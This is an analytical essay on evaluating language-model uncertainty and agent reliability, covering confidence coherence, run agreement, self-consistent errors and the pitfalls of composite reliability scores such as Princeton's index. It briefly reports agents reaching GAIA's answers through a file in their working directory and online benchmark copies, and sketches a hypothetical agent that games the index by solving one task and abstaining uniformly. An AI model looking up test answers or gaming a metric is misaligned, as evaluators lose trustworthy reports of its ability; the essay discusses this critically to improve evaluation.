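If a model's confidence figures are real probabilities, they must also be consistent with one another. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) test this in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* with a set of measures that their conference abstract calls CoherenceBench. Several of the measures use two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of this film born?" In the main experiment, they ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model 16 times on each question.

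| Rule | Measure | Stated confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in all the different answers adds up to 1 | Average deviation | 5.06 | 0 |
| Confidence in the whole equals the product for the two steps | Average deviation | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| The whole is no more likely than its second step | Questions that break the rule | 4.9% | 31.0% |
| Paraphrasing the question changes nothing | Average change | 0.025 | 0.163 |

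The first row shows the clearest failure. Across the 16 runs, the model gave many different answers to a question and rated nearly all of them almost certain, so their probabilities added up to about 6. Agreement between runs passes automatically because the shares of runs giving each answer always add up to 1.

Stated confidence does well in the other rows only because nearly all of its values were close to 1, so their products were also close to 1. On the hard factual questions in the test, its AUROC was only 0.56, compared with 0.83 for agreement.

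Matta and colleagues interpret the 31% as incoherence in the model itself. Part of it is probably due to chance, because any excess counts as a violation. If a model's true agreement were 80% on both the whole question and its second step, 16 runs of each would show higher agreement on the whole question 41% of the time.

The test can also penalise a coherent model for being wrong. Suppose a model mistakenly identifies an Italian as the film's director with high confidence, and therefore answers "Italy" on every run. The second step supplies the real director, whose birthplace the model can't reliably name. Agreement then falls, and the test records a violation even though the model is coherent.

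In smaller tests on other models, the violation rates ranged from 14% to 40%, with standard errors of 7 to 9 points. According to the abstract, common interventions do not change structural violations, but asking Llama 3 8B to reason step by step reduced its deviation from the product rule by 41%. Its sensitivity to paraphrasing hardly changed.

### Does agreement show that an answer is right?

Agreement between runs often helps identify correct answers. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had several confidence signals, agreement among ten answers had twice the resolution of stated confidence (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171), but a worse ECE (0.068 against 0.033). Stated confidence had the better ECE because it stayed near the models' overall accuracy of 28%.

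Meyer and colleagues found the opposite with newer models, where stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers better (AUROC about 0.95) than agreement with three extra answers did (below 0.8). But each model made fewer than ten errors, and three extra answers allow only four levels of agreement.

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (August 2026) proposes a more demanding check, called cross-contextual consistency, in which the tester adds a harmless sentence on the same topic. A remark about tourists at a castle, for example, might precede a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. The score is

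cross-contextual consistency = 1 − distance between the answers with and without the added sentences

where the distance runs from 0 to 1 and compares the two sets of answers as distributions. The team collected 30 answers in each condition. Averaged over 16 models, the score had a higher AUROC than ordinary agreement on all six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Ordinary agreement | Cross-contextual consistency |
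|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 | 0.722 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.847 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| High-school statistics | 0.577 | 0.597 |

The largest practical gain was in calibration on SimpleQA, where expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.393 to 0.166. A model that relies on a weak association may answer from it under one prompt but not when the context changes.

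Because the score compares distributions, a model that answers Canberra half the time and Sydney half the time in both conditions would count as perfectly consistent. Ordinary agreement would be low for that model, so the two measures are better used together.

The statistics result is barely better than guessing. The team's analysis suggests that this is because of a marked cluster of questions in the benchmark on which the models were usually wrong but kept their answers when the context changed.

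### What a model learns when trained to judge itself

A model can be trained to predict its own accuracy from a record of its right and wrong answers. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would put on the right option. The correlation with that probability was 0.04 for the confidence the models stated before training and 0.73 for their predictions after training.

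The team then compared the predictions with how concentrated the model's probability was on one option, whether right or wrong:

concentration = 1 − entropy / log(number of options)

Agreement between runs estimates how concentrated a model's probabilities are. If a model puts 97% probability on a wrong option and 1% on each of the other three, its accuracy on that question is 0.01 but its concentration is 0.88.

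On medical topics absent from the training questions, the predictions of Qwen3.5 9B correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They were far too high on many questions where the model reliably picked a wrong option, and they never fell below 25%, the level of blind guessing. In arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84).

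The difference seems to arise because the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions. When the team tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the models went back to tracking concentration. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions were closer to accuracy on questions similar to the training data and closer to concentration on less similar ones.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can learn how often it is right on familiar topics, much as an outside observer could, but that on other topics it can judge only by how firmly it holds its answer. A model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. The experiment used small models that answered without reasoning, so it doesn't show whether working through a problem would expose such errors.

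### Why steady errors escape

A formula that only compares a model's answers with each other can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one if the model repeats each on every run. For example, if a model always says that Australia's capital is Canberra and Turkey's is Istanbul, both answers get the same score, although Turkey's capital is Ankara. More runs would only repeat both answers. Rewording the question or adding context helps only if it changes the wrong answer more readily than the right one.

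Model A from the first section never changes its answers, so measuring confidence by agreement gives all 100 a confidence of 100%, including the 20 wrong ones.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much harder it is to detect errors that a model repeats consistently. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the original wrong one. Semantic entropy, which measures how much answers vary in meaning, detected other errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54.

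That failure follows from the definition, since the team selected the errors for being unanimous. Methods that don't use agreement also did worse, which is more informative. Probes trained on the model's internal state lost 0.06 to 0.14 in AUROC even when training and test questions came from the same dataset. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

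Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, used rewording instead of repetition to sort the errors of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were corrected by at least one rewording or change of settings, and 36% persisted in every attempt. One right answer was enough for an error to count as corrected, and the typical correctable question still got a wrong answer in more than four out of five rewordings.

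An instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" reduced the persistent, confident errors from 36% to 4%. Most of them were reclassified as expressed uncertainty. But that category required the model to admit uncertainty on only one version of the question, so a user who asked once might still have received a confident wrong answer. Seven uncertainty-based detection methods missed half of the remaining 4%, with large differences between methods.

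Catching errors that a model makes consistently takes information from outside the model, such as a reference document, a calculator or a different model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues improved detection of these errors for every model they tested by adding a probe of a second model's internal state. A second model can't help when both share a misconception, and the cluster of statistics questions suggests that some misconceptions are widespread.

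A tester can estimate how common errors that persist across runs are by grading only the items on which every run agrees. For model A, 80% of these unanimous answers are right, so agreement justifies at most 80% confidence on that benchmark.

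## Combining the measures into one score

A tester who follows the earlier sections ends up with a dozen or more numbers for each model. Someone who has to rank twenty models will want to reduce these to one score per model, which takes four steps: choosing the measures, putting them on a common scale, weighting them and combining them. The choices made at any of these steps can change which model ranks first.

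### Four steps that can each decide the ranking

**Choosing the measures.** The choice of measures can change which model scores higher. Of the two hypothetical models from the tests of context, one ignores its context and never changes an answer. The other, the selective model, changes 85% of its answers when the evidence warrants it and 5% when it doesn't. If the composite includes only resistance to irrelevant material, the model that ignores its context scores 1.00 and the selective model 0.95. If the tester adds warranted updating and averages the two measures, the scores are 0.50 and 0.90. Neither of the published composites described below includes warranted updating, so a model that ignored all evidence would lose no points for it in either.

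**Putting them on one scale.** A good ECE is near 0 and a good robustness score is near 1, so the tester has to convert one of them. A common conversion divides by the worst result in the panel of models:

calibration score = 1 − ECE / worst ECE in the panel

The score then depends on which other models the tester happened to include:

| Model | ECE | Robustness | Sum if the worst ECE is 0.06 | Sum if the worst ECE is 0.12 |
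|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.03 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| J | 0.04 | 0.82 | 1.15 | 1.49 |

H leads J until someone adds a model with an ECE of 0.12. The new model reduces H's advantage in calibration from 0.17 to 0.08, while J's advantage in robustness stays at 0.12. *Encoder vs Decoder* (2024), a comparison of language models, lists "Minimal Change" among its criteria for a good total score, meaning that adding a model should hardly affect the scores of the others. Using 1 − ECE would meet that criterion, and J would lead by 1.78 to 1.67 whichever other models were included. But most models would then have similar, high calibration scores, so calibration would have little effect on the ranking.

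**Weighting.** In a weighted average, the ratio of two weights determines how much gain on one measure offsets a loss on the other. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in robustness offsets a loss of 0.1 in calibration. When the worst ECE is 0.06, model H leads model J at equal weights, but J leads once robustness has more than 58% of the weight.

Suppose one model scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40 on three measures and another scores 0.75 on all of them. The uneven model has the higher arithmetic mean (0.767 to 0.75), but the even model has the higher geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product (0.75 to 0.71). The even model's lead is much larger if only the lowest score counts (0.75 to 0.40). The choice of method depends on whether a strength in one area can compensate for a weakness in another. In customer service, for example, excellent calibration doesn't make up for giving a customer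 a different refund each time.

The plain product, 0.36 for the uneven model, is not the chance that everything goes right, because an ECE-based score is not a probability. Even for true probabilities of success, Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of several agents without evidence that they fail independently.

### The Princeton study

The most thorough attempt at a composite score for agents is a study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They defined 12 metrics in four groups, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers have long treated reliability as more than average performance. They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, which has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and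 the other was the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench.

Each agent made the five runs, worked from the five paraphrases and gave the confidence ratings described in the first section. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the temperature was zero where the model allowed it. The team also added:

- tool failures and error messages, injected with a probability of 20%
- changes to the tools' interfaces, such as new parameter names and date formats
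- a check by GPT-4o for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check

The overall score is the plain average of three groups. Safety stands apart.

| Group | What it contains | Range over the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Sameness of outcomes, steps and costs across runs | 0.69–0.84 |
| Predictability | 1 − Brier score | 0.43–0.84 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept under faults, interface changes and paraphrases | 0.84–0.99 |
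| **Overall** | Average of the three groups above | 0.69–0.87 |
| Safety | 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity) | 0.77–1.00 |

**Consistency.** Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Outcome consistency, calculated with the corrected formula, ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Costs varied most on GAIA, where an agent may have to visit different numbers of web pages. Setting the temperature to zero removed one source of variation, so Rabanser and colleagues caution that agents running at higher temperatures may be less reliable than these figures suggest.

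**Predictability.** Calibration improved clearly in recent models, with the Claude models generally ahead. Discrimination improved less. On GAIA it hardly improved, and it got worse in some of the newest models. On τ-bench it tended to improve, but for most models, dropping the least confident answers still raised accuracy no more than dropping answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

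**Robustness.** Most agents handled broken tools and changed interfaces well, but they differed in how well they handled paraphrased requests, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Paraphrasing hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because a customer-service agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, while an agent on the open web that slightly misreads a request may start a completely different search.

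**Safety.** Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The main finding is that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. An agent can seem both accurate and consistent if it looks up the answers. Before the final version, the team found that agents could reach GAIA's answers through a file in their working directory and online copies of the benchmark, and it closed both routes.

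### How the average is built

The total also depends on smaller decisions, such as how to weight the metrics within consistency. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Methodology* page explains that consistency gives one third each to outcomes, steps and costs, because weighting its four metrics equally would give half the weight to steps, which two of them measure. This choice affects the ranking. The agents placed third and tenth overall have consistency scores of 0.77 and 0.76, but with four equal weights they would have 0.75 and 0.78.

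The scale also matters within a single metric. To compare the types of action in two runs, the paper uses 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, while the March 2026 copy of the *Methodology* page uses 1 minus the square root of the divergence. The airline agent that looked up a booking twice scores 0.98 with the paper's formula and 0.86 with the square root.

The average excludes safety because the most serious violations are rare. Suppose an agent causes the most severe harm in 1% of its tasks and no harm in the rest. Its safety score is 0.99, so in an average of four groups, the harm would lower the result by only 0.0025. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit, which no gain elsewhere can offset. That seems right, but the safety score itself also gives too little weight to severe harm. Its severity weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so deleting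 a company's database counts as only four times as bad as a minor breach.

### Equal weights are not equal influence

Composite scores have a long history outside AI, in university league tables and the United Nations' Human Development Index. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, explain a common misunderstanding about them. A dean rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. If the publication scores have a variance of 7, the other two have a variance of 1 and none of them are correlated, publications account for 78% of the variance in the total. Teaching and administration account for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6%, which must be a slip, because the three shares have to add up to 100%.)

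Giving teaching, administration and publications the same variance doesn't fully solve the problem. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each has a squared correlation of 0.66 with the total, compared with 0.23 for publications. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) shows that in any set of standardised, equally weighted measures, those that correlate more with the others contribute more to the total.

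The results on Princeton's tracker show the effect clearly. These are seven of the 15 agents, identified by rank:

| Rank | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 79.0% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 71.1% | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
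| 11 | 46.7% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 15 | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

Across the 15 agents, predictability ranges from 0.43 to 0.84, while robustness ranges only from 0.84 to 0.99. Predictability therefore accounts for about 71% of the variance in the overall score, compared with 16% for consistency and 14% for robustness. Each share is the group's covariance with the sum of the three group scores, divided by the variance of that sum. No two of the top six agents would swap places if robustness were left out.

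Standardising the three groups so that each has the same spread would move agent 2 into first place, but it would also make every score depend on the panel, as dividing by the worst ECE does. The weights also affect the ranking. Agents 10 and 11 both score 0.76 overall, but doubling the weight of consistency gives them 0.76 and 0.75, while doubling the weight of predictability gives them 0.72 and 0.76.

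A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews, complained that the preprint gave no guidance on choosing weights and asked whether it counted correlated metrics twice. Double counting between the three groups looks modest. The correlation is 0.42 between consistency and predictability, 0.29 between predictability and robustness, and 0.17 between consistency and robustness, although 15 agents are too few to estimate these precisely.

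Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but on the tracker, accuracy has a correlation of 0.93 with predictability and 0.92 with the overall score. These correlations are high mainly because the Brier score depends partly on accuracy.

Agent 3 benefits from this. Its AUROC is 0.54, so its confidence hardly distinguishes success from failure, but its predictability score is 0.81. It would have scored 0.84 by reporting 80% confidence every time. By the same calculation, only three of the 15 agents score higher than they would by always reporting their own accuracy as their confidence. If predictability were the average of the tracker's calibration score and AUROC instead, agent 3 would fall from third place to sixth.

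**Progress in reliability also looks slow partly because of the scale.** From the lowest-ranked agent to the top one, accuracy rises by 58 points and overall reliability by only 18. The contrast is smaller if we compare how far each falls short of a perfect score. The failure rate drops from 83% to 25%, a factor of 3.3, and the shortfall in reliability drops from 0.31 to 0.13, a factor of 2.4. Two of the three robustness metrics are also close to their maximum for most agents, so they can't rise much further. The separate results, such as discrimination on GAIA, are therefore stronger evidence of slow progress than the overall score.

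In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their choice of metrics was partly subjective, though they made it before running the experiments so that the results could not influence it. They also note that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly. A straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they don't expect progress to stay linear, because they think the step from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

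### The Composite Reliability Score

Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, propose a single score for open models that answer questions. They tested ten models on five datasets, including trivia and medical questions, and averaged three components:

- **Calibration** = 1 − ECE / worst ECE in the panel
- **Robustness** = 1 − average loss of accuracy / average accuracy, where the loss comes from typos, back-translated paraphrases and deliberately misleading synonyms
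- **Uncertainty** = (AUROC − 0.5) / 0.5

A model with a total of 0.8 or more is labelled "High", which Salla and colleagues describe as suitable for deployment with minimal supervision. A total from 0.6 up to 0.8 is labelled "Moderate" and means the model needs human oversight. Anything lower is labelled "Low".

The published results contain errors. In the table below, the fifth column gives the printed total and the sixth gives the mean of the three printed components. The last column gives the total recalculated from the stated formulas, using the paper's printed values for ECE, AUROC and robustness.

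| Model | Calibration | Robustness | Uncertainty | Printed total | Mean of components | Total from the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8x22B | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
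| Gemma 2 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.58 | **0.63** | **0.58** | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-3-7B | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.44 | **0.57** | **0.38** | 0.37 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.41 | **0.52** | **0.31** | 0.31 |

The last three printed totals are too high. Correcting Mistral-7B's total moves the model from Moderate to Low. Falcon-7B's printed total is 0.52, but its scores of 0 for calibration and 0.51 and 0.41 for the other two measures average only 0.31.

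The components don't follow from the formulas either. Mistral-8x22B has an ECE of 0.031 and the worst ECE in the panel is 0.062, which gives a calibration score of 0.50, not the reported 0.91. Salla and colleagues say the score uses recalibrated predictions, but the model's best recalibrated ECE, 0.025, would raise its score only to 0.60. Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 2 have the same AUROC, 0.852, yet their uncertainty scores are 0.64 and 0.71. No model reaches the High tier under the stated formulas, and Gemma 2 and Kimi K2 drop to Low.

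Even with correct arithmetic, the tiers would depend on which models are in the panel. On ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.344. If a model with that ECE were added to this panel, Falcon-7B's calibration score would rise from 0 to 0.82 without any change in its answers. This makes the tiers a poor basis for deciding how much supervision a system needs.

Salla and colleagues defend the score by reporting that the top three and bottom three models keep their order under two other sets of weights. However, the printed component scores give a slightly different order when calibration gets half the weight, with DeepSeek R1 just ahead of Qwen3-235B. The margin is small enough to be a rounding effect. The order is mostly stable because all three components put the large models near the top and the 7-billion-parameter models at the bottom. Almost any weights would therefore produce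 a similar order, but the total also adds little to what any one component would show.

### Profiles and minimum thresholds

The simplest alternative is to publish the components without a total. Readers can then apply their own priorities, and often they need fewer judgements than they might expect. For ten of the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker, some other agent is at least as good in all three groups and better in one or more. No choice of positive weights could put any of those ten first. The remaining candidates are agents 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, and choosing between them takes a real decision about priorities. (Agent 7 is the most robust, at 0.99, but among the least consistent, at 0.70.)

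A buyer can also set a minimum for each measure. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* page recommends this for consistency and safety before an agent goes into production, by analogy with aircraft certification. Minimums prevent high scores from offsetting a low one. A minimum of 0.70 on every measure would reject the model with 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40.

The minimum scores should be stricter for an agent that works unattended. Minimums don't rank the models that pass, and a small measurement error can change whether a model passes. A model whose true score is exactly at the minimum passes about half the time. If three of its scores are at their minimums and the errors are independent, it passes about one time in eight. The tester can require the lower end of each confidence interval to meet the minimum, but then a good model may fail because the test was small.

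### Ranking by votes

Voting avoids the problem of a common scale. Each measure ranks the models, and one model beats another if more measures prefer it. The trouble is that the results can go round in a circle, as they do for the top three agents on Princeton's tracker:

- Agent 1 beats agent 3 on consistency and predictability.
- Agent 3 beats agent 2 on predictability and robustness.
- Agent 2 beats agent 1 on consistency and robustness.

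Some of these wins are by only 0.01, so a repeat of the tests could break the circle or create another.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1950, Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. With three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent order for every possible set of rankings.
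- If every measure prefers one model to another, so does the result.
- No single measure always decides.
- The order of two models depends only on how the measures rank those two.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for these problems in results for 22 older models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. They treated accuracy, speed and output length as voters, and found at least one cycle among three models in 51 subjects. Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but then adding a model can change the order of the others. In one subject, adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already ranked, dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

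These counts make voting look worse than it usually is, because a large panel is more likely to contain at least one cycle. When Gordienko and colleagues tested small sets of three to five models, majority voting gave a consistent order in 94% of cases. The order was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but in only 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Cycles become more likely as the measures disagree more, so voting works least well where a composite would be most useful. Calibration, stability and context sensitivity weren't among the measures used, but the tracker's top three suggest that they can conflict in the same way.

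If there is a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting a shortlist, the smallest group whose members each beat every non-member. On Princeton's tracker, that group is agents 1, 2, 3 and 6. Voting also ignores the size of a difference, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as one of 0.40.

### One cost for every answer

A composite can avoid arbitrary weights if all its parts have the same unit, such as minutes or money. The Brier score already has an interpretation of this kind, which Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace to work from the 1960s. Suppose that a user acts on any answer with confidence above a threshold *c*. Acting on a wrong answer costs *c*, and failing to act on a right one costs 1 − *c*, which makes *c* the break-even point. Now average the cost over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

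- For a right answer with confidence *p*, the user fails to act when *c* is above *p*, and the average cost is (1 − *p*)²/2.
- For a wrong answer, the user acts when *c* is below *p*, and the average cost is *p*²/2.

Averaging users' losses over thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives half the Brier score. (The paper's version leaves out the factor of one half.) If users' thresholds are spread this way, a model with a lower Brier score gives them smaller losses on average. The logarithmic score averages the same losses but gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1.

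Real users' thresholds aren't spread evenly. Someone who loses an hour to each error and can check an answer in 5 minutes has a threshold of about 92%, so they gain nothing from a model's ability to separate 20% from 40%. Flores and colleagues therefore propose a version that averages only over a plausible range, for example from 0.85 to 0.95. The scoring rule that penalises wrong answers and allows abstention is the extreme case, with a single threshold. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes plotting the loss at every threshold as a Brier curve, which avoids the need to choose a threshold or range and shows where poor calibration does the most damage.

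To include stability and context, the tester computes the loss for every answer and averages it over runs and wordings, giving common wordings more weight. This average penalises confidence that varies while the answer stays the same, as the variance term in the Brier identity shows. It doesn't penalise a model for alternating between right and wrong answers, because an error adds the same loss whether or not the model got the item right on another run. If inconsistency does harm of its own, the tester has to add a separate penalty for it.

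Models A and B from the first section are each right 80% of the time. In this example, two customers ask each model the same 100 questions. A's confidence is useless, so its user checks all 200 answers, which takes 16 hours and 40 minutes and catches every error. B's user checks only the 40 doubtful answers and loses an hour to each of the roughly 8 errors among the rest, a total of about 11 hours and 20 minutes. But each of those errors usually means that the two customers got conflicting answers. If sorting out a conflict takes another half hour, B's total rises to about 15 hours and 20 minutes, which is still less than A's. If it takes a full hour, B's total is about 19 hours and 20 minutes, and A takes less time.

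Here the ranking depends on how long it takes to settle a complaint, which the user can estimate, rather than on a judgment about whether consistency deserves a third of the weight. The same approach can cover context sensitivity if the test includes both evidence that should change the answer and pushback that should not. However, costs differ for every user. A public leaderboard could publish results for a few typical uses or let readers enter their own figures, but it couldn't provide a single ranking that suits everyone. Costs are also hard to estimate for rare disasters, so hard limits on safety would still be necessary.

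### Is a single number worth having?

The best argument for a single score is its effect on developers. AI companies compete on accuracy partly because it is easy to put in a headline, and a profile of 12 metrics lets each company advertise its best one. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan plan to launch a reliability index, which they hope will encourage researchers and companies to invest in reliability. A single score also makes progress easy to follow, as long as the tasks, scale and weights stay fixed.

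The same pressure is the main argument against a single score, because developers would have a reason to improve whichever component is easiest. For example, an agent could always solve one easy task in a hundred, with full confidence, and give up on all the others in the same way each time, with a confidence of 0. Its outcomes, steps and costs would never vary, its Brier score would be perfect, and it would lose no accuracy under paraphrases or faults. Its overall reliability on the Princeton score would be 1.00, against 0.87 for the best real agent. Rabanser and colleagues want developers to report reliability beside accuracy, which would expose such an agent, but a reader who saw only the index would not know how few tasks it solves.

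A total can also suggest more certainty than its parts support. Adjacent entries on Princeton's tracker often differ by 0.01 or less, and one of the two benchmarks has only 26 tasks. A tester who bootstraps the total must repeat the whole calculation for each resample, including any scaling by the worst model. Pan and colleagues add that agent rankings can change with the choice of tasks and grader, which resampling the same tasks would not reveal.

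When choosing a model, it is safer to compare separate scores, with a few required minimums, than to rely on a general-purpose total. A cost calculation is better still for anyone who can estimate the costs. A public index can defensibly use a total if the scale is fixed, the total appears beside accuracy and all its components, and the index also shows the rankings that other reasonable weights would give. Publishing the components also lets outsiders check the sums, which is how the three wrong totals in the Composite Reliability Score were found.
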